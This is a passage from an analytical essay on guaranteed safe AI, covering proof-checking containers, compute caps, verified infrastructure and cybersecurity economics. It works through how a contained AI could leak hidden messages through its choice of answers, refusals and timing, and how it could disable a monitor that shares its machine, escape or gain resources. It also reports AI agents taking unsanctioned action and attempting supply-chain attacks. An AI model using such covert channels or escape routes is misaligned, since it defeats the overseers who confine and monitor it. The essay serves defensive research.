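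The attackers should also report what it costs to defeat each additional device, because breaking one wouldn't show whether a compute cap could be evaded at scale. If a secret run needs 10,000 altered chips, a cost of $1,000 each comes to $10 million, which a government could easily afford. At $100,000 each, the total is $1 billion, and the work would probably involve many more people who might reveal it.

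The organisers should also slip altered chips into a production batch without telling the inspectors, to measure how many the inspectors find. Aarne and Petrie also want authorised attackers, including intelligence agencies, to try to compromise the factory. Governments might keep their best methods secret, so each would learn more if its own attackers failed than if its rival's did.

Even if hardware passed these tests, chips outside the system would still be a problem. To measure how well inspectors can find them, someone could hide clusters of known sizes and ask the inspectors to search. If they reliably found clusters of 10,000 chips but missed clusters of 1,000, a cap of 10²⁷ operations might be enforceable for now, but a cap of 10²⁴ would not be.

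## Whether general AI can be confined to checkable tasks

A cap on computing limits how much work an AI system can do, but not what the work is for. To control that, advocates of guaranteed safe AI rely on the gatekeeper. They would keep a powerful general AI in a secure container and accept only finished products with proofs. If enough useful work could be done this way, people could benefit from a general AI without needing to trust it.

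### How an untrusted AI hands over its work

Suppose a workshop has two identical machines and four repair jobs. Jobs A and B take three hours each, and C and D take two. Each job has to run on one machine without a break. The manager wants everything done in five hours.

People first write the scheduling problem down formally. The world model lists the machines, the jobs and how long each job takes. The specification requires every job to run once, no machine to do two jobs at the same time, and all the work to end by hour five. Dalrymple told The Cognitive Revolution that the contained AI would receive its problems "in the language of the world model", which leaves it no vague request to interpret.

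The AI then searches for a schedule using any method. It returns one, perhaps A then C on one machine and B then D on the other, with a proof that it meets the specification. A small checker goes through the proof step by step, and nothing leaves the container unless every step follows. If the proof passes, the schedule is released and the workshop uses it.

The proof for this schedule requires only a little addition. For larger problems, Dalrymple expects the best designs and their proofs to be far too complicated for anyone to follow. But the proofs would rest on much simpler scientific assumptions, which he thinks many thousands of scientists could just about audit between them.

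A proof can even use neural networks. Suppose the model gives a tank's rate of cooling, in degrees a minute, as a tenth of the difference between its temperature and the room's, and a network predicts the temperature over time. The prediction can be checked without knowing how the network works. If the predicted curve starts at the right temperature, and its slope always stays within 0.01 degrees a minute of the slope the equation requires, the prediction is never wrong by more than 0.1 degrees. Dalrymple's own example, the Navier–Stokes equations for how fluids move, is harder because small errors can grow quickly in a turbulent flow. A prediction that nearly satisfies the equations may still be far from what the fluid does.

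Dalrymple thinks that building the container is the easy part and that the hard part is getting any use out of an AI that nobody can safely talk to. RAND, an American research organisation, grades the protection of AI models on a five-level scale. Dalrymple expects the top level to become attainable within a few years, because companies and governments fear espionage, and thinks containers could then hold a superintelligence for 20 or 30 years. But the scale covers protecting a model's weights from theft, which is a somewhat different problem from preventing a very capable AI from escaping.

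### Sixteen schedules and a hidden message

The workshop has other schedules that are just as good. The jobs add up to ten hours, so each machine has to run for the full five, with one long job and one short one. Jobs A and C can each go on either machine, and each machine can do its two jobs in either order. That makes 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 valid schedules, all equally fast.

An AI could use this choice to send a coded message to an accomplice outside the container. Picking one of 16 options conveys log₂ 16 = 4 bits, so one schedule a day conveys 1,460 bits a year, or about 180 characters of text. Hiding messages in innocent-looking material is called steganography. Real designs leave room for much longer messages. A drawing with a million yes-or-no details that don't affect its function could hold a 125-kilobyte program.

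Ammann's remedy is to require a proof that the answer is unique as well as correct (*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*). The manager can get a unique answer by adding tiebreakers. Requiring job A on machine 1 leaves eight schedules. Also requiring each machine to do its longer job first leaves two, and then requiring job C on machine 1 leaves one. The AI can now only return that schedule or decline to answer, so its choice conveys at most one bit. Dalrymple's 50 or so tiebreakers for a protective mask serve the same purpose on a larger scale.

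Rules that single out one answer are easy to find. If every candidate is a computer file, people can ask for the valid one that comes first alphabetically. Proving that an answer is the only one is much harder. To prove that a schedule works, the AI has to consider only that schedule, but to prove uniqueness it has to rule out all the others. Twenty jobs on a single machine can be ordered in about 2.4 billion billion ways, so the AI needs an argument that eliminates huge numbers of them at once. Well-chosen tiebreakers make such an argument easier to find, but some problems may have no short proof of uniqueness.

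Christiano (2010) described a related early idea in *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?*. To get a proof of a theorem from AIs that nobody trusts, people ask one of them whether it can find a proof of length 1. It shows any proof it finds to a filter, which reports only yes or no. They then ask a new AI about length 2, and so on, until the filter reports yes. Next, they ask further AIs whether a proof of that length begins with 0, and find each remaining digit the same way.

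Christiano calls the method very inefficient. A proof a million bits long would take about two million questions. The method's safety also depends on the AIs not working together. Any of them can pretend to have found nothing, so a group with a shared plan could steer the search towards a proof that contains a message.

### What still gets through

The one-bit limit applies to each question separately. An AI that can decline on any day can send 365 bits a year. If the workshop stops using the AI after its first refusal, the AI can choose only which day to refuse, if any. That gives 366 possibilities, or about 8.5 bits for the year, but the workshop needs another way to make schedules after a refusal. A refusal can also do harm by itself, for example if an AI that plans a grid's power stations declines on the coldest night of winter.

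The AI could also hide a message in the proof, since there are many ways to write a proof of the same fact, so only the checker should read it. One commenter on Ammann's post points out that the AI could also send signals by answering some questions faster than others. If it can answer in any one of 60 minutes, its choice of minute conveys almost six more bits. Releasing every answer at a fixed time would prevent this. The same commenter worries that researchers who study the AI's inner workings might read a message that the AI had put there for them.

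When uniqueness is too hard to prove, Ammann would accept an upper bound on the entropy of the AI's choice, a measure of how much information the choice can convey. If all 16 schedules remain acceptable, the bound is 4 bits, or about 4.1 if the AI can also decline. The workshop could lower it by asking for all 16 and drawing one at random. But for a large problem, proving how many acceptable answers exist may be as hard as proving there is only one. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, lists bounding what an AI can hide in its outputs in general as an open research problem. That problem includes ordinary language, where a writer has a choice of words in nearly every sentence.

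Uniqueness also doesn't fix a bad specification. If the manager forgot to say that job C must finish before job B starts, the unique answer is wrong even if the AI is honest.

### How much work would qualify

The commenter who asked Ammann what fraction of valuable work people could do under these restrictions is probably Rohin Shah, who works on AI safety at Google DeepMind. The commenter mentions having done part of a PhD in program synthesis, as Shah did, according to his profile from CHAI, a research centre where he used to work.

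One commenter asked about AI that can exploit human psychology, which Ammann had included among the systems to be contained. The commenter strongly expected the approach to fail for such an AI, unless it amounted to not building one or to using it only for tasks with provably correct and unique answers. The commenter also asked how anyone could write a sound model of the human mind. Someone else suggested assuming that people are safe from any hostile message shorter than some number of bits, then limiting the AI to fewer one-bit answers than that. Nobody knows what the number should be, but a limit of 1,000 bits a year would allow fewer than three questions a day.

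In the 2026 interview, Dalrymple estimated that tasks for which people could write a specification with a unique solution generate around 5 to 12% of GDP. In an economy of $30 trillion, roughly the size of the American one, that is $1.5 trillion to $3.6 trillion a year. He limited the estimate to tasks with a unique solution because an AI gains no power by supplying an answer it had no part in choosing. He gave no method or breakdown by industry, so the figure is an informed guess. It also describes what would be possible in principle, given enough time to write all the specifications.

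Earlier expectations were broader. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI V1.2* (2024) expected gatekeepers to make AI commercially usable wherever reliability matters, which it took to mean everything except entertainment, media, advertising and sales. That could cover most of the economy, but this version of the gatekeeper was not limited to problems with unique answers.

A rough calculation helps compare the estimate of 5 to 12% with Dalrymple's 2024 condition that guaranteed systems yield more than 5% of the value of unconstrained AI. Suppose AI did all the qualifying tasks for free, the people who used to do them moved to other work, and the economy kept producing the same mix of goods and services. Output would rise by about 5% if the tasks had made up 5% of the economy, and by about 14% if they had made up 12%.

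| Share of tasks a rival gives to unrestricted AI | Rival's gain in output | Restricted gain as a share of the rival's |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 5 to 14% |
| 80% | 400% | 1 to 3% |

So Dalrymple's condition holds if general AI can do half of all work, but fails if it can do four-fifths. The restriction costs more as general AI improves. The calculation leaves out new products, such as a drug that nobody could design before, and these might make the restricted economy look considerably better.

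The share of GDP also matters less for defence than for competition. Dalrymple calls it "spookily fortunate" that so many well-defined problems are in critical infrastructure. People can choose tasks to suit the method. No one can prove that a genetic sequence is harmless, but engineers might verify that the robots in a factory make only protective masks, which would help against many airborne diseases.

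### Where machine learning does better

In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds doubts that explicit software will outperform machine learning at the things machine learning does best. Some tasks will therefore still need machine learning, and their risks will have to be managed in another way. For example, nobody can define a pedestrian in terms of pixels, so there is no specification for verifying a program that recognises pedestrians.

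This objection most damages Tegmark and Omohundro's original plan to replace most neural networks with ordinary code extracted from them. In a talk in November 2025, Tegmark conjectured that the share of a network's knowledge that people can extract grows as the network becomes more intelligent. If he is right, the objection will weaken with time. But a more capable network might just as easily learn more things that nobody can state as rules.

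Dalrymple avoids some of the problem by allowing small neural networks in the finished product, each with one job. If a network forecasts tomorrow's electricity demand, engineers may be able to prove that its forecast always stays within a certain range, and that the grid's controller is safe for any forecast in that range. The operator keeps much of the benefit of machine learning, but nobody can prove that the forecasts will be correct, so the operator has to rely on ordinary tests to check their accuracy.

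A shortage of proofs is becoming less of an obstacle. *GSAI Seminar March 2026* (Lummis, 2026) announced a talk by the researcher Theodore Ehrenborg on the difficulty of moving from mathematics to software. At the time, AI's most impressive proofs were of mathematical theorems, and their techniques didn't carry over directly to programs. By October, Claude was writing proofs about real software libraries. Dalrymple's estimate therefore depends more on how many tasks people can specify than on how many proofs AI can find.

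### A tool in a loop

Hatfield-Dodds also thinks it would be unstable to build only "tool AI", which answers questions and takes no actions. Someone could ask the tool for the best next action, expressed as commands for a robot, and send those commands to the robot. A program could then tell the tool what happened and ask again. Hatfield-Dodds says the only difference between a tool and an agent is "a trivial for-loop", meaning a line or two of code that repeats a step.

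A loop can be safe, as with the heated tank's controller, where a single proof covers every pass. If every command must pass a gatekeeper, repeating the process can't cause anything that the specification and the world model rule out. The danger comes from people who run the loop without a gatekeeper or write their own specifications. An AI that solves any well-defined problem could give a thief a sequence of messages that gets through a particular firewall, along with a proof that it works. Someone other than the user therefore has to decide which problems the AI may accept.

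Omohundro replied in a comment on Ammann's post that people don't need AI systems with their own goals and the freedom to pursue them. He argued that an AI that accepts only formal problem statements and returns solutions with proofs can solve any problem people want solved just as well. This claim is hard to reconcile with Dalrymple's figure of 5 to 12%. Much of what people pay for, such as comforting a patient or negotiating a contract, has no formal statement.

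Omohundro doesn't deny that people can turn tools into agents. Small models such as Microsoft's rStar-Math had done well at mathematics, and he thought even AI on phones might be able to cause harm. He therefore wants infrastructure that can withstand unconfined agents, and in this he largely concedes the point about instability.

An older article, *relevant limited AI*, raised a similar difficulty about a "Provability Oracle", an AI that reports only whether a theorem is provable. Such a system might be safe, but nobody had described a way to save the world with it, and its existence wouldn't stop anyone from building other kinds of AI. The objection about usefulness is weaker now that AI-written proofs cover real software, including Signal's encryption code, but nothing has weakened the objection that people could still build other kinds of AI.

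### The agents people use

In late 2026 the leading AI companies are building and selling general agents, which make plans, write and run code, and operate other programs. Users describe what they want in ordinary language, and most requests have many acceptable results. The agents have great freedom in what they produce, and most of their work comes without a proof.

Confining general AI to tasks with unique answers would rule out running a business, because nobody could write a specification under which one plan is provably best. The testing company Andon Labs has had AI models run simulated businesses, and Nathan Labenz, host of The Cognitive Revolution, cited its finding that Claude used ruthless tactics while OpenAI's GPT did not.

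Labenz also worried about agents that betray their users in perhaps one long task out of a thousand. A company that ran 10,000 such tasks a day would see about ten betrayals a day. Dalrymple, a leading advocate of proofs, suggested combining many different agents so that no single defector matters, rather than checking each task with a proof. If five agents vote and each independently goes wrong once in a thousand tasks, a majority goes wrong about once in 100 million. But if they share a flaw from similar training, they may all go wrong together, and the vote adds little.

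### Who would accept the restriction

Some buyers would limit AI to checkable tasks even if no law required it, because they can't use the technology without a proof. Grid operators have held back from multi-agent learning because it lacks a guarantee. Labenz mentioned Amazon's proof that one cloud customer can't break out and interfere with another, which is valuable to Amazon because its customers share machines. Buyers like these often wouldn't use an unproved system anyway, so they lose little by accepting the restriction.

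When a general agent already does the job, a company may prefer it to a safer, confined system. Suppose the agent would save the company $10 million a year but has a 1% annual chance of causing a disaster that costs the company $500 million. A confined system would save $4 million a year with no such risk. After subtracting the expected loss of $5 million, the agent is still worth $5 million a year, so the company prefers it. If the disaster would also cost the public $5 billion, the expected public loss of $50 million a year makes the agent a bad choice for society, but the company has no financial reason to consider that loss unless the law makes it pay. Liability rules could therefore achieve some of what a ban would, provided that the company could afford the damages.

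Competition between developers is harder to change. Dalrymple has given up on a worldwide consensus. He now thinks many companies and governments would rather race than have everyone slow down, even if that could somehow be arranged. He says a serious warning could change this, if it came from the AI's own behaviour and not from people misusing AI.

### Evidence that could change minds

In early 2025 Hatfield-Dodds called guaranteed safe AI "vaporware", a product announced but never delivered, and asked for a demonstration project. Another commenter thought this unfair to a proposal less than a year old, and said the projects ARIA was funding should serve as tests. ARIA later cancelled the phase in which those projects would have used proved controllers in practice. The recent proofs about software are a partial answer to Hatfield-Dodds, but they don't show a dangerous AI doing a company's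 work from inside a container.

The estimate of 5 to 12% would be fairly cheap to test. Researchers could draw 1,000 tasks at random from real jobs, weighted by pay, and give specialists with AI assistants a week to specify each one. Reviewers would then look for bad answers that satisfy the specification. If they found no such answers for about 100 of the tasks, the result would support Dalrymple's guess. If only ten tasks passed, advocates would have to drop the idea that confinement preserves a useful share of AI's benefits. If 300 passed, the critics' case would be weaker.

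Researchers could test for hidden messages by training one AI to smuggle a secret key out through its answers and a second AI to recover it. If the second AI recovered more bits than the proof allowed, the container would have a leak that nobody had modelled. To test Tegmark's conjecture, researchers would need to try turning a series of increasingly capable networks into verified code. If the conjecture is right, the code will keep a growing share of each network's performance as the networks become more capable.

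None of these experiments would show whether anyone will accept the restriction. The best evidence would be a large company that, without a law requiring it, used a confined AI for several years to do work its competitors gave to general agents.

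## Whether guaranteed parts lower the overall risk

Most companies will probably go on using general agents without a gatekeeper, so guarantees have to lower the risk mainly by protecting whatever those agents, or the people misusing them, might attack. Some of the harms they could cause have to pass through a machine that engineers can secure, but others don't, and the case for proofs is strongest where an attacker has to get through software. Tegmark and Omohundro's claim is therefore too broad. They wrote that provably safe systems could counteract every risk in an overview by the Center for AI Safety, which includes bioterrorism, automated warfare and rogue AI that seeks power.

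### Why proofs might favour the defender

An attacker needs only one way into a network, so defenders have to close them all. Suppose outsiders can reach 200 of a company's programs, and each has a 1% chance of containing a flaw that would let them in. The chance that at least one has such a flaw is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. If proofs cut each program's chance to one in 10,000, the overall chance falls to about 2%. But if the company removes all such flaws from half the programs and leaves the other half alone, the overall chance is still about 63%.

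In its May 2026 call for cybersecurity projects, ARIA argues that proofs could bring the chance that low for pure cyber attacks, because they would leave no unintended behaviour to exploit. ARIA also wants proven boundaries between programs, so that an intruder who breaks into an unverified one can't reach the others, as on DARPA's helicopter.

The argument does not cover four kinds of attack. An attacker can trick an employee, exploit a badly configured system, plant malicious code in a product before the customer installs it, or work out a secret key from physical traces such as a chip's power use. ARIA accepts that these attacks do real damage and need other defences. It argues that if proofs prevented attacks through software flaws, defenders could concentrate on these other attacks, and a successful attack would be harder overall.

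### How much of the damage is pure cyber

ARIA concludes that a robust defence against cyberattacks would be worth at least a trillion pounds a year. It bases this on two uncertain estimates: that cyberattacks cost several trillion pounds a year worldwide, and that the pure cyber share is 30 to 40%.

The total comes from a European Commission estimate of £5 trillion for 2020, twice the figure for 2015. ARIA extends the trend to £10 trillion for 2025, which it calls a naive projection. That £10 trillion would be more than a tenth of the world's economic output, which is hard to believe.

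For the pure cyber share, ARIA cites two annual reports, Google's *M-Trends 2025* and Verizon's *2025 Data Breach Investigations Report*. Both mainly count break-ins, so they don't show what share of the money was lost to each kind of attack. In Google's report, attackers started by exploiting a software flaw in 33% of the cases where investigators could identify the first step. Verizon's figure was about 20% of breaches. An attack that starts with a software flaw may continue with a stolen password, which makes it only partly pure cyber. ARIA says the 30 to 40% leaves out phishing, other deception and supply-chain attacks, but it doesn't mention badly configured systems, which its own definition also excludes. The true share could easily be below 30%.

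As an illustration, take 35%, the middle of ARIA's range. Suppose verified software covers half of the systems where these losses occur and prevents 90% of the losses there. Total losses fall by 0.35 × 0.5 × 0.9, or about 16%. But some attackers will switch to phishing and other routes, and if half of the prevented losses return that way, the reduction is only about 8%. With Verizon's 20% instead of 35%, the two reductions are 9% and 4.5%.

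Even 4.5% of £5 trillion is £225 billion a year, so verified software could be an excellent investment although most of the losses would remain. But average losses are a poor guide to catastrophic risk. Ransomware gangs, which cause a large part of today's losses, want victims who can pay. Someone trying to black out a country would choose different targets and might be willing to spend much more.

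### The UK's network tests

ARIA's call gives examples of how good AI has become at finding software flaws. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 flaws in the Firefox browser in two weeks, and Firefox's developer rated 14 of them as high-severity. Claude Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw let anyone crash a machine by connecting to it.

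Tests by the British government show that models can now carry out whole attacks as well. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network called Zero Energy, the hardest the institute has used. In April, Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete the institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network. Zero Energy has stronger security controls, and its builders didn't deliberately leave a way in. Its design had been through a security review, according to the institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both broke into the network without human help in every run they completed, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

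Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, the fastest of which took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. If the model's true success rate were below 78%, it would succeed 12 times in a row less than 5% of the time. But the conditions favoured the model. No security team was watching the network, a setup error gave the model a head start, and the institute had switched off the safeguards that normally limit its use for hacking.

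The missing safeguards make the result less relevant to the public version of GPT-6.2 Astra but more relevant to open-weight models, whose safeguards anyone can try to remove after downloading them. The AI Security Institute found earlier in 2026 that leading open models were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months before them. It warned that open models might not match the most recent jumps so quickly. If they do keep that pace, criminals could have a model with these abilities by the middle of 2027.

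*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded by saying organisations must reassess their resilience now. The tests are good evidence that defenders have little time, but weaker evidence that proofs are the right defence, because that depends on how the models got in. Verified software would stop an attack that relied on a bug in that software, but not one that relied on a password left in a shared folder.

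### Criminals and infrastructure

Proofs would help against some crimes committed with AI but not others. A verified mail server could stop a gang from breaking into a hospital through a bug in the server's software, but it would not stop the gang from cloning the finance director's voice and asking for a payment.

In Tegmark and Omohundro's bioterrorism example, a verified DNA synthesiser would stop the plot unless the terrorists could find an older machine without the check. Removing dangerous material from an AI's training data can also make it less useful to terrorists. The AI Security Institute found this effective for open-weight protein models, but warned that further training might undo it. The synthesiser's check would still work even if the AI had no safeguards left.

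For a power company, the most useful verified component may be a firewall of the kind Dalrymple proposed, because it could keep out unauthorised commands even if the equipment behind it is old and full of bugs. Such a firewall would not have prevented the blackout in Spain and Portugal, which began with problems inside the grid.

The firewall also doesn't protect a company from its own AI. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), in *Load-Bearing*, warn that AI is becoming part of the core functions of US critical infrastructure faster than operators can guard against the risks. An operator that gives an AI authority over its equipment also needs something like the simplex architecture, which requires a sound model of the physical system.

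### Stolen models and AI that spreads

A thief who copies a model's weights can run it without its developer's safeguards. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes data centres that could protect trained models even from the most capable states. The design divides the building's systems into separate zones, connects them with formally verified protocols, and uses data diodes, which let information flow in only one direction. The operator has to accept limited connectivity and software that is hard to change.

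A verified limit on outgoing data can slow the theft of a model's weights, but it also restricts how many people the model can serve. Suppose the weights fill a terabyte, and a proven component lets no more than 10 kilobytes a second leave the building. A thief working over the network would need more than three years to copy them. But that limit also allows only about 1,700 words a second, enough for a few dozen simultaneous conversations. A commercial service with millions of users would need a far higher limit, which would let a thief copy the weights in hours or minutes. The limit also wouldn't stop an employee from carrying the weights out on a disk, or a developer from publishing them.

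Other researchers are working on the software that serves models to customers. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) describes Keystone, an ARIA-funded project with collaborators at Imperial College London and the Swiss university EPFL. Such software saves time by processing many customers' requests together and reusing earlier work when two requests begin with the same text. The Keystone team wants to prove that the software with these shortcuts computes exactly what a simple version would. This could rule out some mistakes that mix up customers' data. It wouldn't show that the model's answers are harmless, because software that runs the model correctly also reproduces its harmful answers.

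To spread on its own, an AI would have to get out of the computers it runs on and then find others. Verified isolation could block its escape, and verified versions of common software would leave it fewer machines to break into. It might still rent computers with stolen money or persuade someone to run a copy.

Recent incidents suggest that misbehaving agents won't limit themselves to pure cyber attacks. During a routine test in 2026, the AI Security Institute discovered that AI agents had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. In October it published an investigation into why Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, had pursued an unsanctioned supply-chain attack. It had also found that GPT-6 Astra attempted such attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. ARIA's argument leaves out supply-chain attacks, among other routes. Proof-carrying code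 would help against some of them, because a customer who checks an update's proof doesn't have to trust the supplier, but it would catch only harms that the specification forbids.

A single component can still make a large difference if several dangerous routes depend on it. Suppose an AI could escape at will and then try two ways of causing a disaster, each with an independent 10% chance of success. The chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.9², or 19%. If engineers close one of the two routes, a 10% risk remains. If they instead reduce the AI's chance of escaping to 10%, the total risk falls to a tenth of 19%, or about 2%.

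This gives engineers a reason to start with isolation, operating-system kernels and remote-login software, which many attacks have to get through. The benefit depends on the AI needing to escape. Isolation doesn't protect anyone if the AI's owner has already given it an internet connection, a bank account and permission to use both.

### Persuasion, and losing control without an attack

Proofs protect least against manipulation. Verified messaging software can show that a message really came from someone's bank and that nobody altered it, which would stop an AI from impersonating the bank. But the software would still correctly deliver a very persuasive message that an AI sent under its own name. Omohundro also wants to design social institutions that manipulators provably can't exploit, but proving this would require a sound model of how people respond to pressure and flattery, which nobody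 has.

Institutions can limit what one deceived person can do, and software can enforce those limits reliably. Suppose a company's payment system provably releases large sums only when two employees approve. If a manipulator has a 10% chance of deceiving each of them independently, the chance of deceiving both is 1%. But if a forged contract that convinces one employee would usually convince the other, the chance of deceiving both stays close to 10%.

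People could also lose control of AI without any break-in or deception. A company might let its AI make more and more decisions because the results are good, until its staff could no longer take over. Or a developer might use a misaligned AI to help train the next one. In each case people have authorised what the AI is doing, so access controls would not block it.

Verified components can at least preserve the means of intervening. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, suggests proving that an agent can operate only in approved systems and can't read or write anything outside its permissions. Engineers could similarly prove that an agent can't alter its own activity log or disable the switch that stops it. Somebody still has to read the log, notice that something is wrong and be willing to use the switch. A developer who doesn't realise that the AI is misaligned may lose control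 of it even if all these guarantees hold.

### One layer among several

Some people who work on formal methods have settled on a position between Tegmark and Omohundro's early claims and the critics' doubts. Quinn Dougherty, who writes a newsletter on the subject, describes verification in *beliefs about formal methods and ai safety* (2025) as a layer of Swiss cheese, meaning one imperfect safeguard among several, because a proof can show that a program meets its specification but not that the specification matches the world. Dougherty thinks earlier position papers caused problems by promising more than this.

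Dougherty has given up on proving things about the AI itself. In 2024 Gross and colleagues tried to write compact proofs about very small transformers doing a toy task. The computation needed to check those proofs grew almost with the cube of the network's width, so a network 100 times as wide would need nearly a million times as much. Dougherty regards this as roughly a negative result and prefers to secure the software around the AI. A researcher in AI control once told Dougherty, "my survival plan routes through SSH a lot", referring to the standard program for logging in to remote computers.

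On this view, ordinary and extreme risks call for much of the same work but justify different amounts of it. Everyone benefits from a more secure power grid, but the possibility of an escaped superintelligence could justify spending more on security than would be worthwhile against human attackers alone, because the extra security might slow the AI's attempt to take over.

Even the critics accept a version of this position. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds calls verification an important part of the portfolio of safety methods, but warns against overstating what it can do. *AI Security Priorities* ranks verification ninth in importance. It says that proofs can't remove every risk, but that securing only the parts people can formally define would still substantially reduce the ways an agent could exploit a system. In *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, Ammann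 also argues for a portfolio, because nobody knows when dangerous AI will arrive and she wants researchers to have the best available combination of methods ready at each stage.

According to Dougherty, Omohundro would rather close the gap between the specification and the world than fully embrace defence in depth. Closing that gap would make the guarantees far stronger, but the work on power grids shows how hard doing so is, even when engineers understand a system's physics well.

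How much protection a layer adds depends on whether it fails independently of the others. Suppose verified isolation stops 90% of an AI's escape attempts and a monitor catches 80% of the rest, so that 2% succeed. If the monitor runs on the same machine, and any AI that defeats the isolation can also switch the monitor off, 10% succeed, the same as with no monitor. Engineers can reduce this problem by running the monitor on separate hardware and proving that the AI's machine can't send commands to it.

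### Acting elsewhere, old equipment and false confidence

Critics of Omohundro's plan to secure infrastructure have pointed out that an AI could avoid that infrastructure and build its own in a hidden place, perhaps underground, using self-replicating machines. Omohundro agrees that hidden AI could be a huge problem. In his long-term design, every AI runs on a single proven infrastructure, and he expects the period before that to be the most dangerous. He suggests that rival states might accept networks of sensors if the sensors were proven to report only a specified violation. These sensors could reveal a secret data centre, but only if somebody had placed them near it.

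Before an AI could build its own factories, it would need chips, electricity, money and equipment that other people control. Protected systems would make these harder to steal, but they wouldn't prevent the AI from earning money and buying what it needs through a company that looks legitimate. Against this threat, verified infrastructure mainly gives people more time to notice what the AI is doing.

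They may not have that time if operators install the verified systems slowly. An operator that replaces 5% of its original equipment each year takes ten years to replace half of it, but open models have recently caught up with the leading ones in months. Omohundro himself expects a hard transition, possibly with great loss of life, while systems not designed for verification remain open to attack.

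Operators can shorten the transition by protecting old equipment instead of replacing it, as the engineers did on DARPA's helicopter. They can also start with software that many systems share, because one verified library can reach thousands of products through ordinary updates. The proofs about Signal's existing code suggest that some widely used software won't need rewriting. But someone still has to test each update and find a safe time to install it, and AI that writes proofs faster doesn't remove that delay. ARIA says adoption by operators is the "ultimate test of success" for its programme.

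Guarantees could also make people careless. Suppose a plant's old controller fails once in 100 years on average, and a backup catches nine failures out of ten, so an accident happens about once in 1,000 years. The owner installs a verified controller that fails once in 500 years and removes the backup as unnecessary. Accidents now happen once in 500 years, twice as often as before, although the new controller is five times as reliable.

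The word "guarantee" makes this mistake easier to make because it covers both weak and strong claims. The weakest kind of proof that Ammann describes shows only that an estimate would become correct if a computer ran for long enough. A risk estimate of 1% today could still be too low, and a buyer told that the risk is "guaranteed" to be 1% may not realise this.

Ammann proposes combining proofs with existing safety methods and monitoring the system after installation. Sellers could also state each guarantee's conditions in terms an operator can check, such as the largest power station the grid can lose or the longest delay a message can have. The owner in the example would have been much safer keeping the backup, with an accident only once in 5,000 years. But removing a backup that acts once in 500 years looks like an easy way to save money, so regulators may have to require owners to keep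 it.
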